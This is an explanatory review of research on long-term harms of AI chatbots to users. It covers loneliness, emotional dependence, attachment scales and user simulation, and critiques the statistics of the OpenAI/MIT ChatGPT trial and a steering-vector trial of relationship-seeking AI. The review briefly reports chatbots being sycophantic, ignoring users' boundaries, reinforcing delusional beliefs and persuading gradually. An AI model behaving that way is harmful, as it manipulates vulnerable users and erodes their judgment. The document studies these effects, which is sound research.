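# Measuring the long-term harms of AI systems to their users, and modelling users for safety tests

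## What a long-term harm to a user is, and how it can be measured

Many people use conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, and companion apps such as Replika, every day for work, advice or company. Researchers study how this repeated use affects people over weeks, months or years, including how they feel, what they believe, what they can still do unaided and how they get on with others. This research draws mainly on psychology and the study of how people use computers. In most safety testing, testers instead send a system prepared prompts and score each reply for dangerous or offensive content.

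Suppose that one user mentions low mood ten times in a single sitting, and another mentions it once a week for ten weeks. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair to show what scoring single replies misses. Both users could type the same ten messages and receive the same ten kind and sensible replies. A test that scores each reply separately would give both cases the same marks, because the replies don't show when the messages were sent. Reading the whole transcript helps little if it has no dates. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that ten mentions in one sitting may be mere curiosity, while ten weekly ones may point to a lasting problem. But someone who returns to the subject ten times in an evening may also be in acute trouble. The example has no outcome data behind it, but on either interpretation the right response depends on how much time the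 mentions span.

### Definition and kinds

A long-horizon harm is one that appears, or becomes serious, only through repeated use over weeks, months or years. The definition refers to how long a person uses the system, not how long the harm lasts. One piece of bad medical advice can injure a person for life, but it is not a long-horizon harm, because a test of single replies could in principle catch it.

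Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, use the related and somewhat wider idea of "interaction harms", which arise from sustained exchange with a system, including within one long conversation. They describe a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply passes the usual safety checks, but the student's decisions and emotional dependencies shift in a worrying direction. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, distinguish long conversations from long-term use more sharply. They treat single-turn, multi-turn and long-term harms as different in kind, partly because a person may be unable to perceive the slowest ones.

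Mitchell and colleagues sort long-term effects into four kinds. Socio-affective effects concern attachment and relationships. A user may come to treat the system as a friend or partner, and this bond grows as the system retains more of their shared history. A user may also rely on the system emotionally until their human relationships suffer. Cognitive effects concern skill and judgment. People lose abilities they stop practising, and they come to trust the system's answers more or less than they should. Epistemic effects are changes in what a person believes or values, including the reinforcement of delusions, a gradual convergence of political or moral opinion, and persuasion spread over so many sessions that no single one looks manipulative. Clinical effects are the onset or worsening of mental illness, and compulsive use.

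The categories overlap. Emotional reliance that a user cannot control, for example, would count as both socio-affective and clinical. The list can help researchers decide which harms to study, but it contains no estimates of how common or how large these effects are. Some of the evidence for it also comes from older technology, such as studies in which people who navigated by GPS learned less about their surroundings.

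### Four ways to be gradual

Harms of the same kind can develop in different ways, and each way calls for a different measurement.

Many small effects on a user may add up over time. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a person who makes hiring decisions and receives slightly biased answers from an AI system. One such answer has little influence, but hundreds may shape how that person chooses. To detect this kind of buildup, researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly and record how much they used the system between measurements.

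A harm may also stay hidden until circumstances change. For example, a person who has an AI draft every difficult letter may send better letters for a year, and notice that they have lost skill only when the tool is unavailable. A study that ends before then would find the improvement in the letters but miss the loss of skill.

Persistence is how much of a harm remains after a person stops using a system. Low mood that lifts within days of deleting an app is a lesser harm than a friendship that lapsed while the person was using it and does not recover. The two can look equally bad during use, so researchers can only tell them apart by measuring after use ends.

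Finally, the user and the system may change each other. A system with memory and personalisation adapts its replies to what the user has told it, and the user's reactions to those replies shape the next ones. The best-known example is a delusional spiral, in which a user's confidence in a false belief grows through repeated exchanges with a chatbot. The position paper *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Require User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that harms in personalised systems evolve with the user's history and that static evaluations can miss them. A fixed list of prompts cannot reproduce this loop, because what a real user types on the tenth day depends on the replies from the previous nine.

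### Harm compared with what

To say that an AI system made someone lonelier is to compare two situations, one of which never happened. Write Y(AI) for a person's loneliness after a period of chatbot use, and Y(c) for the loneliness the same person would have felt after doing c instead. The effect of the chatbot relative to c is

Y(AI) − Y(c),

and on a scale where higher numbers mean more loneliness, a positive difference is a harm. The alternative c is the comparator. It may be no AI, a different AI, another person, or whatever the user would otherwise have done. Nobody can observe both terms for one person. A randomised trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance, gets round this by making the groups alike on average at the start, so that the later difference between them estimates the average effect.

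*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports a set of experiments whose results depend heavily on what the AI companion is compared with. In one, online participants spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion built on a GPT-3 model, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. Another group chatted with the same AI but believed it was a person. All participants rated their current loneliness before and after, on a scale that went up to 100.

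| How participants spent 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| AI companion, believed human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The companion chatbot's measured effect depends on what it is compared with. If we subtract the comparator's change from the companion's, the companion does about 11.7 points better than doing nothing, 3.7 points better than YouTube, and 0.4 points worse than a stranger, which is practically no difference.

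These results are less certain than they look in the table. De Freitas and colleagues recruited 601 people and excluded about half for failing a comprehension question, though they report that the results held with those people included. The groups began at quite different levels of loneliness. When no human partner turned up within a minute, the software moved the waiting participant to the disguised chatbot, which weakens the random assignment. The fall in loneliness after YouTube narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064), but a significant change in one group and a nearly significant change in another are weak evidence that the two changes differ. "On par with a stranger" means that the experiment found no difference between groups of 54 and 46 people, and with groups that small it could have missed a moderate difference.

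In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin uses these experiments to argue that the choice of comparator can change an effect's sign as well as its size. He points out that the comparators did not include time with friends or family, and that a chatbot might well look harmful next to that. He raises the same objection to experiments on sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to affirm the user whether or not this is warranted. The right comparator depends on the purpose. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs to compare them with each other. Measuring the effect of chatbots on society requires a comparison with what people would have done otherwise, and for most users nobody has good records of that. This alternative also changes as adoption spreads, because the friends people would have called may be using chatbots too.

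A longer experiment by De Freitas and colleagues shows how much the timing of the measurement matters. For seven days, one group chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each session, while a control group only gave a daily rating. The companion group's ratings averaged 36.6 before sessions and 30.7 after, and the after-session ratings were significantly below the control group's on four of the seven days. But ratings drifted down from day to day in both groups, and no faster with the chatbot than without it. The companion group's average before sessions was slightly below the control group's rating on the second day (37.1) and above its ratings on the third (35.0) and fifth (33.1). Loneliness fell during the sessions every day, but these reductions did not visibly accumulate. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026),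 describes them as "momentary".

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia measured loneliness over two weeks and found a less favourable result for chatbots. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that they assigned 296 first-semester students to text an unfamiliar fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write one sentence in a journal each day. On day 15, only the students who had texted a person reported less loneliness, a fall of around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot reduced negative mood but did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness. In one experiment by De Freitas and his co-authors, the chatbot did beat journaling, but they measured loneliness right after a session rather than after two weeks,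 which may be enough to explain the disagreement. The two teams also studied different people, and first-year students can easily find company.

At least one longer comparison favours the chatbot. In a study covered by PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, Replika users were less lonely after one, three and five months than a control group with access to counselling and mental health events. The groups had similar loneliness scores at the start, which makes the comparison more credible, but they may have differed in other ways.

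### What researchers record

Because loneliness is a feeling, researchers measure it by asking people about it. The UCLA Loneliness Scale contains items about feeling left out or lacking companionship, and De Freitas and colleagues used a three-item version worded to measure how lonely people felt at that moment. Wellbeing scales are broader. Some measure satisfaction with life as a whole and others measure growth, meaning and purpose, and a chatbot could plausibly raise one and lower the other. Mitchell and colleagues also list scales for mental effort, confidence in one's own abilities, values, symptoms of depression, and dependence on chatbots. The scales for chatbot dependence are new and disputed.

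A questionnaire at the end of a month relies on participants' memory. Daily sampling, which psychologists call ecological momentary assessment, asks short questions once or several times a day and picks up changes that a monthly questionnaire would obscure. But participants tire of it, and being asked so often may change their answers. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that the control group's loneliness fell during the week because a daily check-in felt like care.

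Self-report has a deeper problem when the harm changes the person's own standards. Ifländer and colleagues describe users who feel that their emotional responses are entirely their own, although a system has gradually reshaped those responses. Such a user could sincerely report high satisfaction. Someone who has grown used to an endlessly patient chatbot may likewise rate friends as difficult without noticing that their own standards have changed. Some of the harm would fall on those friends, and a questionnaire for the user cannot measure it.

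Behavioural records avoid part of this problem. Researchers can log how long people use a system, count their contacts with others, or set them a task without AI and score the result. But these records reveal little about how people feel. Someone who spends two hours a day with a chatbot may do so because they are isolated, may become isolated as a result, or may just enjoy it. A quicker method is to have a language model estimate a person's loneliness or depression from what they type. Mitchell and colleagues regard such scores as weak approximations, since a user who never mentions despair may still feel it. Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues point out that finding manipulative language in a system's reply does not establish that it changed anyone's decision. Any such proxy, a quick measure that stands in for a later human outcome, needs its own evidence that it tracks that outcome.

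Because the scales have different lengths and units, researchers often convert results into an effect size, d: the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which expresses how widely individual scores spread. Suppose that chatbot users average 44 on a loneliness scale, non-users average 40, and the standard deviation is 20. Then

d = (44 − 40) / 20 = 0.2.

Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2, the two groups' scores overlap almost entirely. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user is lonelier than a randomly chosen non-user about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

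Published values of d need careful comparison because they can be calculated with different standard deviations. De Freitas and colleagues compared a caring companion with a chatbot that could only help with sums, units and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion, which they report as d = 0.30, and rose by 0.5 with the limited chatbot. The difference between these changes is 9.2 points, only slightly more than 8.7, yet they report it as d = 0.50. The first value implies a standard deviation of about 29 points, which is the spread of loneliness among people. The second implies about 18, the spread of the *changes* in loneliness, which is smaller because people differ much less in how much 15 minutes changes their loneliness than in how lonely they are.

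An average can also hide the people who matter most for safety. A mean rise of 4 points in loneliness could come from everyone becoming 4 points lonelier, or from one person in ten becoming 40 points lonelier while the rest do not change. The value of d may be similar in both cases.

### Trials, field studies and simulations

A randomised trial is the most direct way to show that an AI system caused a change. Researchers can vary a single feature, such as how warmly a chatbot talks, and hold the rest fixed. A trial's weaknesses grow with its length. In the seven-day experiment, 23 percent of the chatbot group dropped out against 14 percent of the control group, probably because chatting took about 20 minutes a day and the daily rating took little more than one. Dropout biases the comparison if those who leave differ from those who stay, though De Freitas and colleagues found similar results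 when they included the dropouts in the analysis. Participants also know that researchers read their conversations, and they chat on a schedule set by someone else. Most trials last weeks, so they can't detect a harm that takes a year to appear.

Field studies observe people who use AI for their own reasons. They include analyses of chat logs, diary studies, and panel studies, which question the same people at two or more times. Logs can contain millions of conversations, enough to find events too rare to appear in a trial of a few hundred people. But they cannot establish the direction of cause. If heavy users are lonelier, the chatbot may have isolated them, or lonely people may have sought out a chatbot. Companies own most of the logs, and those that users choose to publish come from a small, self-selected group. Logs also don't record what happens outside the chat, such as how the user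 slept or whom they stopped calling. OpenAI and MIT researchers have narrowed that gap by pairing ChatGPT logs with surveys of the same users.

In a simulation, a program plays the user. Researchers can simulate a teenager or a patient with delusions in conversations that no ethics board would allow with a real person, and they can repeat the same conversation with a different AI system. Mitchell and colleagues note that simulated people tend to behave less realistically as conversations lengthen, and to fall into demographic stereotypes. A simulation can establish what a system does when a certain kind of user says certain things, but not whether a real person would be harmed by it.

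The designs are most useful together. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that researchers first use human experiments to establish which of a system's behaviours affect people, and then build cheap automatic tests for those behaviours. These tests would still score replies, but there would be evidence linking the scores to effects on people.

### Models of the user

Every safety test rests on an assumption about the user, if only that the user is average. A user model makes that assumption explicit by describing, in equations, a profile or a program, how a user thinks, reacts and changes. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) distinguishes models based on stated rules or probabilities, which a reader can inspect, from models learned from data. It adds that a simulation can be useful without being perfect.

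An evaluation that ignores who the user is can overrate the safety of even a single reply. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to health and money questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable users faced several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A language model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with it. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"), but for highly vulnerable users the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). In a second study, the researchers added up to five personal facts to the question so that the systems could adapt their advice, but the gap did not fully close.

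Kempermann and colleagues did not formally check their automatic judge against human experts, and a model told that a user is poor and ill may give an answer a lower score for that reason alone. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but scores dropped for all three systems and in both subjects.

Their profiles are fixed, which is enough for one question about debt, but simulating the user who mentions low mood every week for ten weeks requires a model that changes. In *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), for example, a language model plays the user and carries a written record of that user's inner state from each session to the next. Its instructions let beliefs and values shift slowly and only for good reason, while emotion and intention respond to every turn. A test of the ten-week case would also need to simulate what happens between sessions, such as bad nights and cancelled plans. According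 to Mitchell and colleagues, most current simulators cover only a few sessions.

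## A month of ChatGPT use: the OpenAI and MIT trial

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional conversation with ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 981 people used the chatbot for four weeks. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analyses conversations that users had started for their own reasons. ChatGPT looked quite different in the two studies because researchers decided how people in the trial would use it.

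### Design of the trial

Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 adults in the United States through an online recruitment service and paid $100 to those who completed the study. Each participant received a new ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and had to talk to it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes and one of three kinds of topic, which gave nine conditions. In text mode, the voice function was off. The two voice modes differed only in a hidden instruction, which told ChatGPT to be either "formal, composed, and efficient" or lively, expressive and responsive to the user's emotions. One topic group received a personal prompt each day, such as a request for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for. Another received a daily non-personal prompt, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology,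 and the third could discuss anything.

The trial had four main outcomes, all based on questionnaires.

| Outcome | What participants rated | Range | Average when first measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Eight statements, such as lacking companionship | 1–4 | 2.22 |
| Socialising | Six questions about how many relatives and friends they see, confide in or could ask for help | 0–5 | 3.23 |
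| Emotional dependence | Five statements about needing the chatbot, such as being unable to bear losing it | 1–5 | 1.45 |
| Problematic use | Eleven statements about compulsive use, such as losing sleep or hiding it from family | 1–5 | 1.20 |

The researchers measured loneliness and socialising before the trial began, but first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting. The baselines for these last two measures therefore include any change during that week. Their averages were also close to the bottom of the scale, which means most people rejected nearly every statement.

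The analysis included only 39 percent of those enrolled. Some dropped out, and the researchers excluded others who skipped the daily task three days in a row, sent very few messages, answered surveys late or used the wrong mode. The nine groups started with about 282 people each and all finished with at least 99, so no group lost nearly everyone. But groups that lose similar numbers can still lose different kinds of people, for example, if sociable people leave because a formal voice bores them and shy people leave because an effusive voice embarrasses them.

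### What the assigned conditions changed

The clearest effect of assignment was on how long people used ChatGPT. Participants with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, those with the neutral voice 5.56 and those using text 4.35. People who could choose their topic used it for longer than people with a daily prompt. Some of the gap between voice and text probably comes from how the researchers estimated time. If two messages were less than a minute apart, they counted the actual interval. Otherwise they counted 15 seconds, even if someone had spent three minutes composing a message. The text group's average was below the required five minutes, which also suggests an undercount.

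ChatGPT's replies also differed between the modes. An automatic classifier rated 47 percent of its messages in text mode as empathetic, compared with 43 percent in the engaging voice mode and 29 percent in the neutral one. The classifier also flagged ChatGPT for ignoring a user's boundaries in 3 percent of text messages and 12 to 14 percent of voice messages, perhaps because the voice modes sometimes interrupted users. Any difference in outcomes between text and voice in this trial could therefore come from what ChatGPT said as well as from how users received it.

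The next table gives the main estimates for the final week, adjusted for each person's starting score, age, gender and minutes of use. The first three columns of numbers are for randomly assigned groups, and the last column is for people who chose to talk for longer.

| Outcome | Neutral voice vs text | Engaging voice vs text | Personal vs open topics | One standard deviation more daily minutes |
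|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.11 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

Fang and colleagues concluded that people who used voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people who used text, but that these advantages faded with heavy use. They also concluded that personal conversations made people slightly lonelier but less dependent. All of these differences are tiny. The largest, 0.11 points of dependence, has an effect size of about 0.16, and the difference in loneliness between voice and text has an effect size of about 0.05.

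The statistics also make the differences look more certain than they are. The regression behind the table lists 981 people but 4,896 degrees of freedom, which should be slightly fewer than the number of independent observations. This figure is what the software would report if it counted each person five times, once for each survey from the start to week four (981 × 5 = 4,905, minus nine estimated coefficients). Repeating the same people adds no information, but it shrinks the standard errors by a factor of √5, about 2.2. After correcting for this, the only differences between assigned groups that would remain statistically significant are the engaging voice's lower dependence and, barely, its lower problematic use. The reported harm from heavy use of the neutral voice would no longer be significant either. In a separate analysis that correctly accounts for the repeated surveys, Fang and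 colleagues found no significant effect of mode or topic on any outcome, although that analysis averages over all the weeks and would dilute an effect that appeared only at the end.

Adjusting for minutes of use creates another problem, because the assigned mode affected how long people used ChatGPT. Suppose an engaging voice keeps moderately lonely people talking for eight minutes, while only very lonely people type for that long. Comparing people who used it for eight minutes would then mean comparing moderately lonely voice users with very lonely text users, and voice would look beneficial even if it had no effect on loneliness.

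The published figures allow a rough estimate without this adjustment. They imply that daily minutes had a standard deviation of about 2.6, so the engaging voice group talked for about 0.7 standard deviations longer than the text group. Adding back the dependence that went with those extra minutes gives

−0.114 + 0.7 × 0.106 ≈ −0.04

points of dependence, which is close to nothing. The same calculation for loneliness gives −0.01. So the trial offers little support for the idea that a voice reduces dependence. It also offers no support for the opposite fear, that a warmer and more human-sounding chatbot would make the average user more dependent within a month.

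Another result came partly from random assignment. Voice users heard either a male-sounding or a female-sounding voice, and Fang and colleagues report that people who heard a voice of the opposite gender to their own ended up 0.17 points lonelier, several times the effect of mode or topic. But this was one of dozens of factors in an exploratory analysis. The paper also gives two conflicting descriptions of how the variable was coded, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

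### What went with heavier use

Most participants used ChatGPT for roughly the required minimum, but average daily use ranged from one minute to almost 28. People who talked for longer finished the month lonelier, socialised less, and reported more dependence and more problematic use. These associations are more robust than the effects of mode and topic. All four would remain significant with the corrected standard errors, and all four also appear in the analysis of weekly surveys.

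These associations with usage time still don't show that longer use caused the outcomes, because the researchers randomly assigned modes and topics but let participants choose how long to use the chatbot beyond the first five minutes. Heavy and light users in the same condition may already have differed in other ways. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, but that can't account for later events. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, without either change causing the other.

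Dependence may also lead to heavier use, rather than the reverse. The measure of problematic use partly overlaps with the measure of amount of use. Its questionnaire asks people whether they spend more and more time on the chatbot and whether they devote excessive time to it, so heavy users would score higher even if their use did them no harm.

Phang and colleagues show how confusing such correlations can be. Less sociable participants used ChatGPT more, and heavier users became less sociable (a correlation of −0.22), yet the least sociable participants became more sociable on average. A likely explanation is regression to the mean. People who report an unusually empty social life in one survey have often had a bad week, and tend to report a fuller social life in the next survey whatever they do in between.

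In their heading for these results, Fang and colleagues nevertheless write that daily use "impacts" loneliness and socialising. The organisations' joint summary, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), more carefully describes the links with extended use as correlations that are "not causal". Researchers would have to assign the time people spend using ChatGPT to find its effect, for example by capping use for some people and encouraging it for others.

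### Emotional use on the ordinary platform

The trial required people to talk to ChatGPT about subjects that many of them would never have raised. To see what people do unprompted, Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million automatic classifications on more than 3 million conversations. ("Nearly 40 million interactions", the figure in the joint summary, seems to refer to the classifications.)

A language model labelled the conversations, and nobody at OpenAI read them. The model received each conversation with a question, such as whether the user was seeking emotional support or whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name, and returned a label. It first answered five broad questions about loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. If it found none of these in a conversation, the system skipped the related questions from a set of 20 more detailed ones. The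 researchers kept the labels and linked them to user identifiers, but did not store the text for the study.

The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT in real time. Anyone who ranked among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on any day joined a group of "power users", and the system tracked their later conversations. About 6,000 power users spoke mainly English. Most of them triggered most of the emotional labels rarely or never, often in less than 1 percent of their conversations. In the top tenth, the labels appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. The people in the top tenth differ from label to label.

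This concentration matters for the trial because a harm to one user in a hundred would barely change its averages over 981 people. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users at the time, so even a harm to one in a thousand would affect 400,000 people.

Power users' emotional use mostly stayed level or declined over periods of up to three months, although it grew in a small minority. This is some evidence against the idea that heavy use usually escalates. But people entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, so some decline was likely anyway, and the records contain no information about people who stopped using ChatGPT altogether.

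The researchers also showed a short survey to power users and to randomly chosen voice users, and received 4,076 answers. Only a minority in either group regarded ChatGPT as a friend. The researchers could compare answers with conversations for around 400 respondents, and those who regarded ChatGPT as a friend sought support from it or expressed affection more often. This agreement is a useful check on the classifiers, which OpenAI had otherwise validated only on a small set of internal examples. But the classifiers are still proxy measures, and can't show whether users benefited from the comfort they sought. In some analyses, a single flagged message was enough to flag a whole conversation, which makes long conversations look more emotional than short ones. Researchers have since applied similar automatic analysis to conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

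The two studies disagree about whether people are more emotional in voice or text conversations. In a preliminary sample of almost 400,000 ordinary conversations, most emotional labels appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned participants to voice or text, Fang and colleagues found the most emotional content in text. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Without the trial, researchers might easily have concluded from the platform data that voice makes people emotional.

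### The missing group without a chatbot

Loneliness fell by about 0.02 points a week across all conditions during the trial, and socialising also fell. Every participant used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group to show whether it contributed to either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. Repeated questioning could also have contributed, as it may have in the seven-day experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

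In the notation used earlier, the trial can estimate Y(engaging voice) − Y(text), but not Y(no chatbot). If the nine conditions had all raised loneliness by the same amount, or all lowered it by the same amount, comparisons between them would show no effect. The small differences between modes are therefore not evidence that ChatGPT is harmless or that it helps.

Adding such a group is difficult because almost half the participants already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week. If the researchers had left one group to its usual habits, it would have included many regular users, and the trial would have measured the effect of a few extra minutes a day. If they had made the group give up chatbots, the trial would have measured the effect of withdrawal from an existing habit. Both effects would be worth knowing. The next section covers a later trial of the same length, which varied how strongly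 the AI sought a relationship with the user.

### What dependence scales measure

The trial's questionnaires limit what it can show about dependence. Fang and colleagues took their dependence items from a scale for unhealthy attachment to another person and replaced the person with a chatbot. The items concern craving and emptiness, so someone who can no longer write an email without ChatGPT but feels nothing for it would score close to the minimum.

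Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, compared scores on such scales with whether people considered themselves dependent. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. As a group, these 74 still scored on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale in the survey, including versions of the two that Fang and colleagues had used. Their median response to a statement about being emotionally dependent on chatbots was the lowest possible.

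In their written answers, participants described dependence as using chatbots constantly for all kinds of tasks, wanting to save effort, and handing over learning, decisions and emotional problems to them. Several said their own abilities were fading. Only five of the 74 mentioned using chatbots for companionship. The two groups differed in how often they turned to a chatbot, but not significantly in how long they spent using one, so minutes per day may be a poor measure of this kind of dependence.

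The young adults' answers don't show that the scales are wrong. The 74 also tended to reject the statement that they relied *too much* on AI chatbots. People may call themselves dependent on a chatbot as they would on a car, meaning that they use it constantly and would miss it. A questionnaire about craving and loss of control should give such a person a low score.

Researchers also disagree about whether attachment and addiction are the right concepts. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of chatbots and robots. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but they found that the studies did not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They prefer to describe a wide spectrum of involvement. Because the review covers only 12 studies,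 it is better evidence that research on the question is thin than that chatbot addiction does not exist.

The wider literature has similar problems. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) examined 51 papers and found that terms such as attachment, dependence and problematic use referred to different processes. Of the 22 papers that reported original data, Yan rated the evidence as weaker in 16 and moderate in six. These ratings are one person's judgment, and Yan does not present the review as reproducible.

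The dispute depends partly on how strictly one defines attachment. In psychology, an attachment figure is someone a person turns to when distressed, draws confidence from, and misses badly when apart. The review *Human-AI attachment* reports that some scholars want to apply this full definition to AI, and cites evidence that the companion app Replika can evoke such behaviour. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), De Freitas goes further, arguing that AI companions engage both the human attachment system and the urge to look after others unusually strongly. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve when a companion's personality changes after an update. Attachment theory would predict this grief, but people also grieve for things they never turned to in distress, so grief alone can't show that these users are attached in the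 full sense.

There is still a good case for keeping the scales. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, scores on individual items from the dependence scales rose with people's own view of their dependence, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. A randomised trial compares averages between groups, so it can use a scale that rises and falls with dependence even if nobody knows what score should count as a problem. Such a scale would be much less suitable for diagnosing individuals or estimating how many users are addicted.

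The extreme items also describe things that happen to some people. Neuroscience News reports on a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who felt addicted to chatbots or feared they were. Some could not stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious when they tried to quit, or saw their work and relationships suffer. These people chose to write about addiction, so the posts can't show how common it is, but a questionnaire without the extreme items would miss people like them.

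The existing dependence scales have no obvious replacement. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment or a central role in managing emotions. Asking people directly whether they are dependent leaves each of them to define the word. Trials could sensibly keep these scales, so that results stay comparable, and add separate questions about practical reliance and tests of what people can do unaided.

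New scales also need to measure something that existing ones don't. The October 2026 editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* discusses a 15-item AI Attachment Scale, built from studies of 1,259 people. The scale covers emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and respect or moral concern for AI. The editorial raises the question of whether difficulty in adapting to the loss of a particular AI relationship would add anything to existing measures of attachment and general dependence. Researchers could find out by giving all the questionnaires to the same users before a companion app changes or shuts down, then recording who is still distressed months later.

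## Four weeks with an AI that seeks a relationship

Fang and colleagues used a hidden instruction to change ChatGPT's manner and compared two voice styles. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested five levels of how strongly an AI system sought a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, people who talked to the friendlier versions were sadder to see the conversations end and became more interested in AI companionship. On average, their emotional and social health ended up no different from that of people who talked to colder versions.

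### A steering vector as a dose

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them in a series of layers before it produces a word. A steering vector is a fixed list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer. If h is the list for one piece of text and v is the steering vector, the model continues its calculation with

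h + λv

instead of h. The multiplier λ (lambda) is the dose. At λ = 1 the researchers add one full copy of the vector, at 0.5 they add half, and at −1 they subtract a copy. At 0 the model behaves as usual.

The simplest way to find such a vector, described in *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face*, is to run a model on pairs of answers that differ in one respect, such as length, and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. Kirk and colleagues instead trained their vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. A relationship-seeking reply might joke, express emotion, claim personal experience or show an interest in growing closer to the user. G(v) is how much adding v raises the log-probability of the relationship-seeking reply, minus how much it raises that of the relationship-avoiding reply.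 The training searched for a vector that makes G(v) as high as possible and G(−v) as low as possible, so that the same vector can push the model towards either kind of reply. After comparing many candidates, the researchers chose one for layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, a model with openly available weights.

The researchers steered the model because users can override a written instruction, though an instruction would have been simpler. They simulated users who asked, midway through a chat, for a friendlier or more tool-like style. Models given their persona as an instruction shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

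Next, 297 people took part in a calibration study. They read and held conversations at seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5, then rated the AI on six scales, such as cold to warm and tool to friend. They also rated its coherence and ranked replies produced at different doses. The relationship-seeking ratings rose in a roughly straight line with the dose, but the coherence ratings did not. In automatic tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, most scores stayed within 2 to 5 percent of the unsteered model's at doses between −1 and 1. Scores got worse outside that range, so the researchers kept within it. Because the relationship-seeking ratings kept rising with the dose, if people in the main results like a dose of 1 less than a dose of 0.5, it isn't because the vector stopped working at the higher dose.

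The model also became more sycophantic as λ increased, with its score on sycophancy tests rising from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = 1.5. Some of the effects attributed to relationship-seeking in the trials could therefore come from the AI agreeing with people more.

### The two trials

Both trials ran in the United Kingdom between April and June 2025, with adults recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, or 20 sessions. Of the 1,996 who had at least one session, 91 percent reached the last day, and dropout didn't differ between conditions. Attrition is a much smaller concern here than in the ChatGPT trial.

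Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a dose, a type of conversation, and an AI with or without memory. There were five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), with about 400 people at each. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal topics such as health, careers and relationships, and the other half debated British policy with an AI that argued in favour of a proposal. Participants chose each day's subject from a menu of 25. The AI with memory, which half the participants used, received summaries of their earlier conversations and an instruction to use them. For everyone else, the AI started afresh each day.

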